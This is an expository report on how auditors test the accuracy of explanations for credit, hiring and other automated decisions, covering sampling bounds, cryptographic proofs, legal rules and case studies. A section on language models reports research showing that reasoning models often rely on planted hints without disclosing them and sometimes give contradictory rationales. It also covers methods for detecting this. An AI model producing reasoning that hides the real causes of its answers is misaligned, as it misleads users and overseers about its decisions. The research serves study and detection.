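Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use a threshold because an average would hide the difference between a few terrible explanations and many mediocre ones. They don't treat locality as a measure of quality. A region that contains only the applicant always has a local loss of zero, since the rule just repeats her decision. If the region is the whole population, the rule has to match the model's decision for everyone, and the lender could use the rule instead of the model.

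The assessor in their framework sees a random sample of applicants, with the model's decision on each one and the explanation for it. It can't submit its own applications or look inside the model. It must estimate the explainability loss within two tolerances. ε₂ is the permitted error in the estimated share, and ε₁ sets a margin around the threshold γ, since nobody can tell a local loss of 19.9% from one of 20.1%. If γ is 20%, ε₁ is 25% of γ and ε₂ is five percentage points, the estimate must be at least the share of explanations with a local loss of 25% or more, minus five points, and at most the share with a local loss of 15% or more, plus five points.

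### How many cases does the assessor need?

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that a fairly simple method works if the regions are large enough. The assessor splits the sample in two and uses one half to test the explanations in the other. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of cases it needs is at most

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

With the tolerances above, this comes to about 4,400 if each region holds at least a tenth of all applicants, and about 400 million if the smallest region holds one applicant in a million.

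They also prove a lower bound, which shows that better statistics can't remove the problem. It applies when ε₁ and ε₂ are both below 1/48, γ is below one third and λ is below ε₂². The data must also be "non-degenerate", which roughly means that for every possible applicant there is at least one feature, such as an exact income, whose precise value almost nobody else shares. Then for any method the assessor might use, there is a model and a set of box-shaped explanations with locality λ that will defeat it. If the number of cases is no more than

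c₀ / (m · λ^(1 − c₁m)), where m is the larger of ε₁ and ε₂,

the estimate falls outside the tolerances with a probability of at least one third. The constants c₀ and c₁ are the same for every model and dataset. As the tolerances shrink, the exponent approaches one, so the number of cases grows in proportion to 1/λ, as it does in the upper bound.

The proof shows that pooling evidence from thousands of regions cannot make up for having too few cases in each one. It constructs models for which a handful of cases in a region carries no information about whether the explanation is good there.

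The bound is less useful as a guide to sample sizes. The proof uses a constant of 1/2,592, so the guaranteed minimum can be far below what an assessor would need in practice. The bound is also a worst-case result, and many real models and explanations will be easier to audit than the ones in the proof. But an assessor brought in because nobody trusts the lender can't safely assume that it has one of these easier cases.

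### A worked example

If the assessor has 1,000 past applications with known outcomes and the model was right about 900 of them, its accuracy is 90%, give or take 1.9 points. That margin is the same whether the model uses two features or 2,000.

The assessor next checks the explanation for one refusal, which is a box with a condition on each of 20 features. Each condition covers half the range of its feature and admits half of all applicants. If the features are independent, the box contains (1/2)²⁰ of the population, or about one person in a million. The assessor has 1,000 applicants, so the expected number of others in the box is about 0.001. Even if it pools the explanations for all 1,000 applicants, each with a box this small, it can expect to find only about one other applicant across all the boxes.

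The number of conditions in the explanation matters more here than the number of features in the model:

| Conditions in the explanation | Other applicants expected in the box, from a sample of 1,000 | Sample needed to find about 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 31 | 8,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 256,000 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 262 million |

(With 250 people in the box, the assessor could estimate a local loss of 20% to within about five points.)

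So an explanation with two broad conditions is quite testable. Real features also tend to be related, as income and borrowing are, so the box usually contains more people than calculated here. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that Anchors can give auditable explanations for tables with few features, so their claim that groups of users without access to the model can "never" audit explanations is too strong. The claim holds much better for images, where they argue that the regions contain almost no realistic pictures, than for a short credit file.

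The arithmetic also gives lenders a bad incentive to add conditions to their explanations, which can make them look more precise while making them almost impossible to check.

Asking for larger regions doesn't always solve this. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe an artificial dataset in which the cases lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. They consider explanations that give a linear rule for a ball around a case on the outer sphere, as gradient methods implicitly do. Such an explanation either has a local loss of at least one sixth or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion. Credit data don't look like nested spheres, but the example shows that even a simple pattern can force a choice between an inaccurate explanation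 and one that covers too few cases to check.

### A lender that lies about its reasons

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies a more powerful assessor, which can submit any application and receive the model's decision with an explanation. Its main question is how quickly the assessor can find out whether a particular feature, such as sex or postcode, ever changes the decision.

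If the provider is honest, explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries an assessor needs. For a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, one exact counterfactual is enough, because the closest application with the opposite result differs from the original only in features that the model uses. For one decision tree trained on census income data, the assessor needed an average of 11 queries when it could see the path through the tree behind each decision, compared with 248 with random testing. Anchors can be useless in the worst case, but typical ones more than halved the number of queries on the same data.

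The provider might instead lie by using a different model to produce every label and explanation it gives the assessor. Yadav and colleagues say the assessor cannot detect this from the answers. They suggest having the provider give the model being assessed to a trusted third party that answers the queries.

A provider may also give correct decisions but false explanations. A lender might do this if the assessor already had a file of real decisions and could catch the lender lying about them. To check a box-shaped explanation, the assessor draws realistic applications from inside the box and counts how often the model gives the stated decision. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the measured rate is off by Δ or more after n draws is at most 2·exp(−2Δ²n). Checking one explanation with 95% confidence therefore takes about 740 draws for a five-point margin and about 18,400 for a one-point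 margin.

The assessor could ignore the explanations and submit pairs of applications identical except for, say, the applicant's sex. If at least 1% of such pairs get different decisions, 299 random pairs give a 95% chance of finding one. The number of pairs needed grows in proportion to 1/Δ, while the work of verifying a box grows in proportion to 1/Δ². Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend that an assessor with good reason to suspect lying use pairs instead of relying on explanations it must first verify.

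This is good advice if the client wants to know whether the lender discriminates, but to find out whether the letters to applicants are true, the assessor has to examine the letters.

### What fuller access changes

Once the assessor can choose its queries, small regions become much less of an obstacle. It no longer has to wait for a one-in-a-million applicant to turn up, because it can create hundreds of them. Some claims become very cheap to test. If the lender says that five years of credit history would have secured the loan, the assessor can submit the same application with five years of history and look at the answer. (The stronger claim that this is the *smallest* change that would have worked is much harder to verify. For some kinds of model it is computationally hard.)

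Queries chosen by the assessor can also expose a fault that may not show up in past decisions. Suppose the model refuses people because they are young and never uses credit history. Nearly all young applicants have short histories, so the rule "short history, refuse" could match the model's decisions on almost every real person in the region. The local loss would be close to zero even though the stated reason was false. An assessor that could submit an application from a 22-year-old with an implausibly long credit history would find this out. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say that passing their audit is necessary for trust but not sufficient, since a provider's explanations can match the model's decisions and still mislead people in other ways.

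Knowing the complete model may not be enough to calculate the local loss, which also depends on how common different applicants are. If the model approves applicants in one corner of a box and refuses the rest, the rule "refuse" is nearly perfect when very few of the box's applicants are in that corner and poor when many are. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for a learner that must estimate the average decision in the region around each case. Even if the learner knows the model's decision on every possible case, no fixed number of samples may be enough when it doesn't know the population. This difficulty arises when there is no limit on how many cases can have regions containing both approvals and refusals without any of the cases lying in another's region. It doesn't arise if the model gives the same answer throughout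 every region.

An assessor should therefore ask for the lender's application records as well as the model. Among five million past applications, about five would meet all 20 conditions. That is too few for a precise estimate, and an explanation that applies to so few people does little more than restate the decision.

As with any copy of a product, the assessor has to check that the copied model matches the live one, perhaps by rerunning recent applications. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call for third-party auditors with access to the model and possibly its training data, but leave the exact kinds of access to later research.

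### Can a true explanation be empty?

Their bounds don't cover SHAP or other Shapley-value methods, because these give no clear region or rule to test. A later paper by von Luxburg and other colleagues, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025), assumes that the provider is honest and calculates every explanation exactly. It examines what the recipient learns about the model's behaviour on other cases.

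They begin with all the models that the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees. The decision on her own application rules some of these out, and the explanation may rule out more. Günther and colleagues call the explanation *informative* if the remaining models can no longer produce every pattern of outputs on a random sample of other applicants that was possible before she saw it. An explanation that leaves all those patterns possible is uninformative, even if it is true. Their main results are:

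| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function | Functions whose slope is limited and can't change too quickly |
| SHAP (a common version) | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchors | Trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees of limited depth, or any tree if the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | Trees of any depth, if it is just some case with the opposite result | Trees of limited depth, or any tree if it is the closest such case |

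The uninformative results have a common cause. A deep enough tree can put every applicant in a sample in a separate tiny region and assign each any decision, without changing the explanation. Günther and colleagues also prove that any finite number of explanations is still uninformative for these complex models (for Anchors, as long as the boxes don't overlap).

The definition is very demanding, though. Suppose the lender truthfully reports that the model refuses 95% of the people in a box. Another applicant drawn at random from that box has a 95% chance of refusal, which most people would call information. Günther and colleagues count the report as uninformative because it doesn't exclude any pattern of decisions with certainty. They leave conclusions that hold only with high probability to future work, and their results are limited to data in tables. The paper shows that a refused applicant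 can't safely infer from SHAP values how a complex model would treat a different application. It doesn't show that SHAP values are useless, and Günther and colleagues say that such explanations can still help with exploring data or debugging.

The positive results may be more useful to assessors. A lender could limit the depth of its trees and tell applicants the limit, or give a radius around each application within which the decision stays the same. An assessor with access to the model could verify some of these facts and include them in its report. The lender could also use a model simple enough to read as its own explanation, such as a short scorecard. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy this loses. For a decision as important as a loan, the lender should at least have to show that the more complex model predicts better before an assessor accepts a model that is harder to check.

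### Cryptographic proofs of explanations

Lenders often refuse access because the model is a trade secret. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies such proofs to LIME explanations.

The lender first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. When a customer applies, she receives a decision, an explanation and a proof. Her computer uses the proof to check that the lender ran the agreed version of LIME correctly on the committed model. LIME samples random cases near the application, and a dishonest lender could keep drawing samples until it got a flattering explanation. To prevent this, the lender and the customer each contribute a random number, and the two numbers together determine which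 cases LIME uses. To save time, the system proves that LIME's final weighted sum is close to the best possible one instead of repeating the whole search inside the proof.

In experiments on three standard datasets, two of them about credit, the lender needed up to a minute and a half to produce a proof for a neural network, and the customer needed about 0.12 seconds to check it. Proofs for a variant that starts from the nearest point where the decision changes took nearly five minutes to produce. The neural networks had only two layers of 16 units each, and the random forests had five or six trees. Commercial models are usually much larger, so proofs for them would probably take longer.

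ExpProof removes two of the obstacles above. The lender can't secretly use a different model to answer, and a customer can check her own explanation without collecting thousands of other people's. But the proof establishes only that the lender followed the procedure. If LIME describes the model badly near her application, the explanation will be poor even though the proof is valid. Yadav and colleagues also warn that a lender could train a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations, and every proof would still pass. They consider faithfulness, stability and resistance to attack to be requirements too, alongside verifiability.

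Proofs of training have been proposed as a way to stop lenders from training models to deceive. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides one for XGBoost, a popular way of building a model from many decision trees. A lender can prove that it produced the committed model by running the standard training procedure on a committed dataset, without revealing the model or the dataset. The proof would expose a lender that had altered the procedure to disguise the reasons for its decisions, but not one that had put biased or doctored records into the dataset.

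Another kind of explanation traces a decision to the training data, for example by estimating whether the model would still have refused the applicant if the lender had left certain past loans out of the training set. Making these estimates involves retraining the model many times. In *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025), a party with plenty of computing power makes the estimates, and a weaker party checks them through a series of challenges. The checker still has to retrain the model, but the number of retrainings grows only with 1/ε², where ε is the error it will accept, and doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. This could be practical for an assessor with the lender's cooperation, but not for an applicant who has only a refusal letter.

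## How are explanations tested in practice, and what have the tests found?

Few lenders can prove to an assessor that their explanations are right, so assessors test the explanations with experiments. Each of the common experiments can pass a false explanation or fail a true one.

### Five tests and their weaknesses

Suppose the lender's tool attributes a refusal to a short credit history and high debts. The most direct test is to lengthen the history, lower the debts, leave everything else alone and resubmit the application. The assessor then repeats the test with two features picked at random. If changing the named features moves the score no more than changing the random ones, the explanation is of little use.

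Changing one feature at a time can make a true reason look false when reasons overlap. If the model refuses anyone with a short credit history or high debts, it will still refuse an applicant with both after the assessor fixes only one. This method can also produce applications that no real person could submit, such as one with no credit cards and a large card balance. The model's output on those may be poor evidence of its normal behaviour.

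To test stability, the assessor runs the explanation tool twice on the same application, since methods such as LIME sample at random. The assessor then makes a trivial change, such as altering the applicant's income by ten dollars, confirms that the model's score has barely moved, and runs the tool again. If the main reason changes from credit history to the number of credit cards, the reasons in the applicant's letter depend partly on chance. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the explanations are correct, since stable explanations can still be false.

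The assessor can also run several explanation methods on one refusal and count the reasons they share. This takes little effort and doesn't require knowing which method is right. But methods built on the same assumptions can produce the same error, and those that measure different things can disagree without any of them being wrong.

An assessor can test an explanation tool by planting a known reason in a model and checking whether the tool reports it. The assessor copies the training data, changes the outcomes so that every applicant with a prepaid phone defaults, and trains a test model on the result. After confirming that the model has learned to refuse these applicants, the assessor runs the tool on its decisions. A good tool lists the prepaid phone as a reason for these refusals and leaves it out for everyone else. The weakness is that the test model isn't the product. Planted reasons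 tend to be simple and strong, and a tool that finds one might still miss a faint combination of forty features in the real model.

The last test checks whether explanations help people predict what the model will do. The assessor shows two groups the same past decisions, gives only one group the explanations, and asks both to predict the model's decisions on new applications. The group without explanations provides a baseline, because people can do well unaided, for example by always guessing "refuse" when the model refuses most applicants. The new applications should include some where the model's decision is surprising, because otherwise people can predict it using common sense about who repays loans. Even then, the result depends on the reader as well as the explanation, so a faithful explanation may fail because it is very technical.

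### What US lenders have to tell people they refuse

These tests matter legally to American lenders because two federal laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, require them to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, says in its official interpretation that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help applicants, and that the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against them.

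That requires the explanation to be faithful, but only loosely. The rules also let lenders choose whom to compare the applicant with, such as people who only just passed or the average applicant. Her credit history might be a principal reason under one comparison but not the other.

### The FinRegLab study of credit models

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) tested how well commercial tools find such reasons. They did the study at Stanford with FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and knew of no other independent public evaluation of its kind. Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The funders included JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth.

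The researchers built four models to predict credit-card default from a credit bureau's records. Two fairly simple models, a logistic regression (a standard weighted-sum model) and a small neural network, used 44 features each. The other two, an XGBoost model and a larger neural network, used all 652. Four companies also contributed their own models.

The researchers then drew 3,000 applicants whose chance of default the XGBoost model estimated at above 10%, and treated them as refused. They asked the companies for four reasons per applicant, about as many as a refusal letter usually contains. Five companies provided them, and the researchers added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME, for nine tools in total.

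They used two tests of faithfulness, which they call fidelity. In the first, they looked for another applicant with similar values on the four named features and checked whether the model approved that person. If it did, something other than the four features must have affected the decision. In the second, they changed the original applicant's values on the four features, in her favour where possible, and checked whether the model now approved her. They also ran both tests on randomly chosen features for comparison.

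| How the tool chose the four features | Complex models: similar applicants approved | Complex models: approved after changes | Logistic regression: similar applicants approved | Logistic regression: approved after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

(A low figure is better in the first test and a high one in the second. The figures are averages over four SHAP tools and three LIME tools.)

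On the complex models, the SHAP tools in the table clearly beat random choice and LIME barely did. For one of the three LIME tools, an average of 42% of similar applicants were approved, which was worse than random. On the logistic regression, LIME did worse than SHAP in the first test but better in the second, so an assessor who ran only one test would have preferred SHAP or LIME depending on which test it was.

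The two remaining SHAP tools differed from the good ones in a small setting. They ranked features by the size of their effect in either direction, so a feature that had helped the applicant could be listed as a reason for refusing her. On the complex models, roughly a fifth of their similar applicants would have been approved, compared with 4% for the others. A report that states only that the lender "uses SHAP" therefore omits an important detail, which is how the tool ranks features.

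The best tools' results also depended heavily on what a reason was taken to mean. The claim "the model refuses people who resemble you on these four features" held for 96% of the matches, but "you would have got the card if these four features had been better" held for only about 13% of applicants, at least for the changes the researchers tried. They attribute the low figure partly to the number of features, since no four out of hundreds have much effect on their own, and partly to applicants who were far from approval. Similar applicants also tend to share many features beyond the four, which makes the first test easier to pass.

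The tools often disagreed. On the complex models, two of the better SHAP tools shared 1.8 reasons out of four on average, and two LIME tools shared 0.3. A model may treat related features, such as 30-day and 60-day late payments, as separate inputs, and Blattner and Spiess argue that much of the disagreement among good tools disappears when such features count as one. That seems a little generous, because the better SHAP tools still agreed on only about 2.3 reasons out of four when features were grouped into 14 types. They agreed on 3.1 with four very broad groups, but with so few groups even tools that perform badly will often match.

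Changing the model made an even bigger difference. When the same kind of SHAP tool was applied to the XGBoost model and the larger neural network, only 30% of the reasons overlapped, although the models were about equally good at ranking applicants by risk. The tool may not be at fault, because two models can predict equally well while relying on different things, and a faithful tool should then give different reasons.

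### Could applicants use the reasons?

The study also asked the companies for changes that would get each refused applicant approved within a year. The companies could suggest more than four changes if necessary.

For the logistic regression, the tools proposed an average of eight changes per applicant, and 80% of applicants would have been approved after making them. One tool got everyone approved with only four changes each, but about half of its changes were larger than any the researchers had seen people make in a year. For the XGBoost model, the tools averaged 62 changes per applicant and a 36% approval rate. The most successful tool reached 98%, but it proposed an average of 235 changes per applicant, too many to be useful as advice. For the larger neural network, the highest approval rate was 73%, with over 500 changes.

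A lender's tools could therefore pass the faithfulness tests and still give it little useful to tell applicants. Blattner and Spiess think that using broader groups of related features could be a more plausible approach than using a few features in isolation.

The study has some large gaps. The researchers didn't plant known reasons, so they can say that one tool beat another or beat random choice, but not that any tool found the true reasons. They didn't ask people to predict the models' behaviour. They also anonymised the results, so a lender can't use them to choose a vendor. The credit bureau required them to hide the names of some features, so they couldn't test how a lender turns a feature into a sentence in a letter.

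### What has happened since

The study is now useful mostly for its method, because the tools and the law have had more than three years to change. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (December 2023) followed up with policy findings, suggesting that adjusting market practices and policy expectations could address both old and new problems with credit models.

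Federal guidance has since become more limited. A 2022 CFPB circular reminded lenders to "validate the accuracy" of tools that approximate a complex model, but didn't specify how. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew this circular, and a 2023 one on refusal notices, on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day. *Federal Agency Interpretation*, from the consumer-law organisation NCLC, points out that the withdrawal notice contained no objection to what any of them said. The requirement to describe the actual factors accurately is in the interpretation of the regulation itself, so it didn't depend on the circulars.

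In 2026 the CFPB also concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover unintentional disparate impact, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The CFPB's conclusion weakens the legal case for the study's separate tests of whether the tools could find the causes of racial disparities.

Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will also have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. This should help a customer whose file lists someone else's debt, but it won't tell her which of the listed items led to the refusal.

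### When a language model explains itself

Many language models write out their reasoning in plain English before they answer. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*, and a vendor might offer it as the explanation for a hiring recommendation. The model generates the text word by word, just as it generates the answer. The text may leave out the real cause of the answer, even though it reads like a record of how the model reached it.

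Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, developed several tests of this in 2023. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four of them:

- Ask for the answer without the reasoning. If it stays the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning.
- Insert a mistake into the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, as it should if the model relies on what it wrote.
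- Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. The answer should stay the same.
- Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer survives, the model didn't need the reasoning.

None of these tests is conclusive. If a question is easy, a model may give the same answer without its reasoning, even if that reasoning described the solution accurately. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a broader objection from Parcalabescu and Frank, who argue that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works internally.

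### The hint experiment

The hint experiment tests whether a model admits to a particular influence. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, then asks it again with a cue added, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the cue has probably influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the reasoning mentions this. Suppose 500 questions produce 100 switches and the reasoning admits the cue's influence in 30 of them. The disclosure rate is 30%, give or take nine points. (Some answers would have switched anyway, because models vary from run to run. The researcher can estimate how many by repeating the questions without the cue.)

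The best-known results come from *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025). In many of its tests, when models trained to reason relied on a hint, they disclosed this less than 20% of the time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) counts this finding among extensive evidence of unfaithful reasoning.

Other results from the same year look better. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. They caution that they measured only one aspect of faithfulness. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that in an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

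The same model's disclosure rate has been measured at under 2%, 59% and almost 95%, depending on the hints and the questions. A vendor could truthfully quote any of these, so a disclosure rate means very little unless the report also describes the hints.

Models can give false reasons without any planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on standard benchmarks and looked for contradictions. For instance, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether drug A is stronger than drug B and when asked whether B is stronger than A, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real reason for the answer. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

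### What the 2026 research adds

Some researchers dispute how much the hint results matter. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published a 2025 post titled *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*. There is a good case for this view, because a model can follow a one-line hint without writing anything down but would probably struggle to solve a long problem that way. Its written steps on hard tasks may therefore be a fairly good guide to its reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into the written reasoning to see whether they carry through to what follows, and similarly concludes that the reasoning's causal role depends on how difficult the task is.

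The result also depends on how researchers grade the model's reasoning and which text they grade. If a model writes "B is plausible, as the professor suggests", one grader may count this as an admission that the suggestion influenced it, and another may not. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the thinking text of open-weight models diverges from their answers, which are often all that customers see.

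Other methods examine the model's internal activity. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used *probes*, small classifiers trained on this activity, to predict whether a model would use a hint. They report that probes applied before the model had written any reasoning did as well as an LLM judge that read all the reasoning, and that probes applied afterwards did better. In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues introduced VERITAS in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. VERITAS translates the model's internal activity at each step into words and trains a classifier to detect unfaithful reasoning. They report that it also works on other datasets and kinds of model.

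These methods are promising for assessors who have the model's weights. The text VERITAS produces is also an explanation and needs testing like any other.

An assessor without access to the model's weights can still adapt the hint experiment to a product. For a hiring tool, it could submit pairs of résumés that differ only in graduation year, find the pairs where the recommendation changes, and check whether the stated reasons include age. If they are about "communication skills" instead, the assessor has found an unfaithful explanation and possibly age discrimination. If no recommendation changes, it has learned only that this cue had no effect on these résumés.

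### What European law requires

The EU's main ruling on the accuracy of explanations is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). A mobile operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. She asked for an explanation under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, but the information she received showed that she had very good credit standing. Dun & Bradstreet had also told her that it gave certain data about her "equal weighting", and it claimed trade secrecy for the rest.

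The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company had to explain the difference between the good result it sent her and the bad one that lost her the contract. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every step would be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand them. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

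The phrase "actually applied" rules out an invented reason, but the court set no error rate or test. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted the company to disclose its formula and a year of other people's scores so that the woman could check her explanation. The court did not require that much. If a company claims that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person seeking the explanation may see.

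The EU AI Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, a right to an explanation. Under *Article 86* (European Commission), they can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article sets no standard of accuracy, though a false explanation would hardly be meaningful, even if it were clear. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people must learn enough to challenge the decision effectively.

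Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore predicts that it will remain secondary to the GDPR. Article 86 may matter most where an official or a loan officer makes the final decision using an AI system's output, because the GDPR right that the court interpreted concerns decisions based solely on automated processing.

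The right's starting date is also unclear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the original date as 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the Act's main rules for these systems to 2 December 2027. According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But Section 1 contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the right may have little to apply to until December 2027. A deployer should get legal advice before relying on either date.

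### What an assessor can responsibly write

"The explanations are accurate" claims more than any of these tests can support. A responsible statement describes what the assessor did and what happened. With figures like those in the FinRegLab study, it might read:

> We tested the four features given as reasons for each of 3,000 refusals by version 4.2 of the model. When we matched each applicant with another who was similar on those four features, the model approved 4% of the matches, compared with 33% when we matched on four random features. When we improved the four features within the range seen in the lender's data, the model approved 13% of the applicants. The reasons describe the kind of applicant the model refuses, but they are not reliable advice on how to get approved.

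This reports findings without an overall conclusion. If the client also wants a conclusion, the criteria need a limit on how often a reason may be wrong, for example that the model may approve no more than 5% of the matched applicants. The report should also give the explanation tool's version and settings, since even a small difference in settings, like the one between the SHAP tools, can change the reasons. A provider may shape its explanations to please an auditor, so the report should state what the provider knew about the tests beforehand.

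For a language model, the assessor can report, for example, that a cue changed 100 answers and that the model mentioned the cue in its reasoning for 30 of them. The assessor shouldn't call the reasoning "the basis for the decision", even if the model usually mentions the cues, because the test covers only the cues someone thought to insert. If an agent keeps logs of the documents it opened and the tools it used, those logs are better evidence of what it did than its own account, though they may not show why it did it.

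The assessor should also test the sentence the applicant receives. A tool might correctly identify "number of card accounts opened in the past six months", but the lender's software might then turn this into "insufficient credit history". Comparing a few hundred letters with the features behind them would take a few days and could expose mistakes that no test of the tool would find.

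## Can a report be relied on when the client pays for it and sets its scope?

Most readers hear about an assessor's report from the client, who paid for it and helped decide what it would cover. The client can present a sound but narrow result as a general endorsement, for example in a sales brochure. The assessor can also soften the result because it hopes the client will hire it again. These problems need different remedies, because an honest assessor can't stop a client from exaggerating, and a full list of exclusions is little help if the assessor has played down the failures.

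### HireVue's hiring assessments

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded interviews and simple games. In spring 2020 ORCAA, a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, audited HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. The software rated applicants on eight qualities, such as adaptability and problem solving. In the use ORCAA examined, the employer interviewed the highest scorers, rejected the lowest and had a person review the rest.

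ORCAA examined whether HireVue's assessments were fair. It interviewed HireVue's staff, one of the company's clients, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants about how the software could fail. It then reviewed HireVue's documents and met the company's experts. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) concludes that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

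ORCAA was unusually clear about the limits of this finding. It hadn't looked at the assessments that HireVue builds for individual employers. It had encouraged HireVue to pick a difficult case, so the chosen case was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business. It checked whether the software's scores matched those that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, but not whether people with high scores later did the job well. It also relied on HireVue's own account of which fixes were finished.

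In announcing the result, HireVue (2021) quoted the favourable sentence and linked to the report, but called the audited assessment "a representative use case". The company may have meant that it had built this assessment in its usual way. Most readers would probably think the finding also applied to its other products, though ORCAA had said it didn't.

The later evidence shows what the audit could have missed, though not that the assessments were unfair. According to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021), HireVue acknowledged that some groups may be less comfortable with being interviewed by software, which could bias all its data. HireVue's records suggested that some groups were more likely to give up partway, but couldn't show who never started, and a comparison of scores leaves out both kinds of people.

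HireVue had been sending about 5% of videos to human reviewers because they contained too little to score, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. The main reason was very short answers, such as "I don't know". To fix this, HireVue checked that its training data contained enough answers like these, then let the software score them. This closed the gap in how often applicants went to a human reviewer, but ORCAA gives no figures for how these applicants scored afterwards.

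In April 2021 HireVue published another outside audit, in which Landers (2021) compared the company's methods with good practice in work psychology. This audit came closer to addressing whether the assessments pick good employees, but following good practice isn't direct evidence that high scorers do well in the job.

### ShotSpotter's 97%

ShotSpotter uses microphones to detect gunfire in cities. Software discards sounds that clearly aren't gunshots, and the company's staff listen to the rest before police are alerted. The company, now called SoundThinking, claims 97% accuracy and has repeatedly paid the consultancy Edgeworth Economics to audit the claim. The consultancy's *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) reports 97.63% accuracy for 2022, with known false alarms making up 0.36% of alerts.

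The audit is narrower than its title suggests. SoundThinking counts an alert as wrong only if a police department reports a possible error and the company's own review agrees. Edgeworth checked that the records were consistent and recalculated the rates, but the method it describes doesn't include firing guns near the sensors or re-examining individual alerts. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 alerts were false, but the police reported only three of them and the company agreed about those three. With no other errors, SoundThinking's way of counting would give an accuracy of 99.7%.

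Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) checked whether some customers report too little by excluding those in the bottom tenth for reporting. Accuracy in 2021 fell only from 97.8% to 97.3%. This is a good check for a few inattentive customers, but it can't detect a problem that nearly all of them share. An officer who finds an empty street usually can't tell whether anyone fired a gun there, and so has no error to report.

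In 2024 New York's Comptroller, who audits the city's agencies, published figures on what officers found when they responded. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* covers 940 alerts from June 2023:

| What the police concluded | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Something else, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
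| Couldn't confirm either way | 771 | 82% |

In eight sampled months, officers confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts each month. In June 2023, they spent about 427 hours on alerts they didn't confirm.

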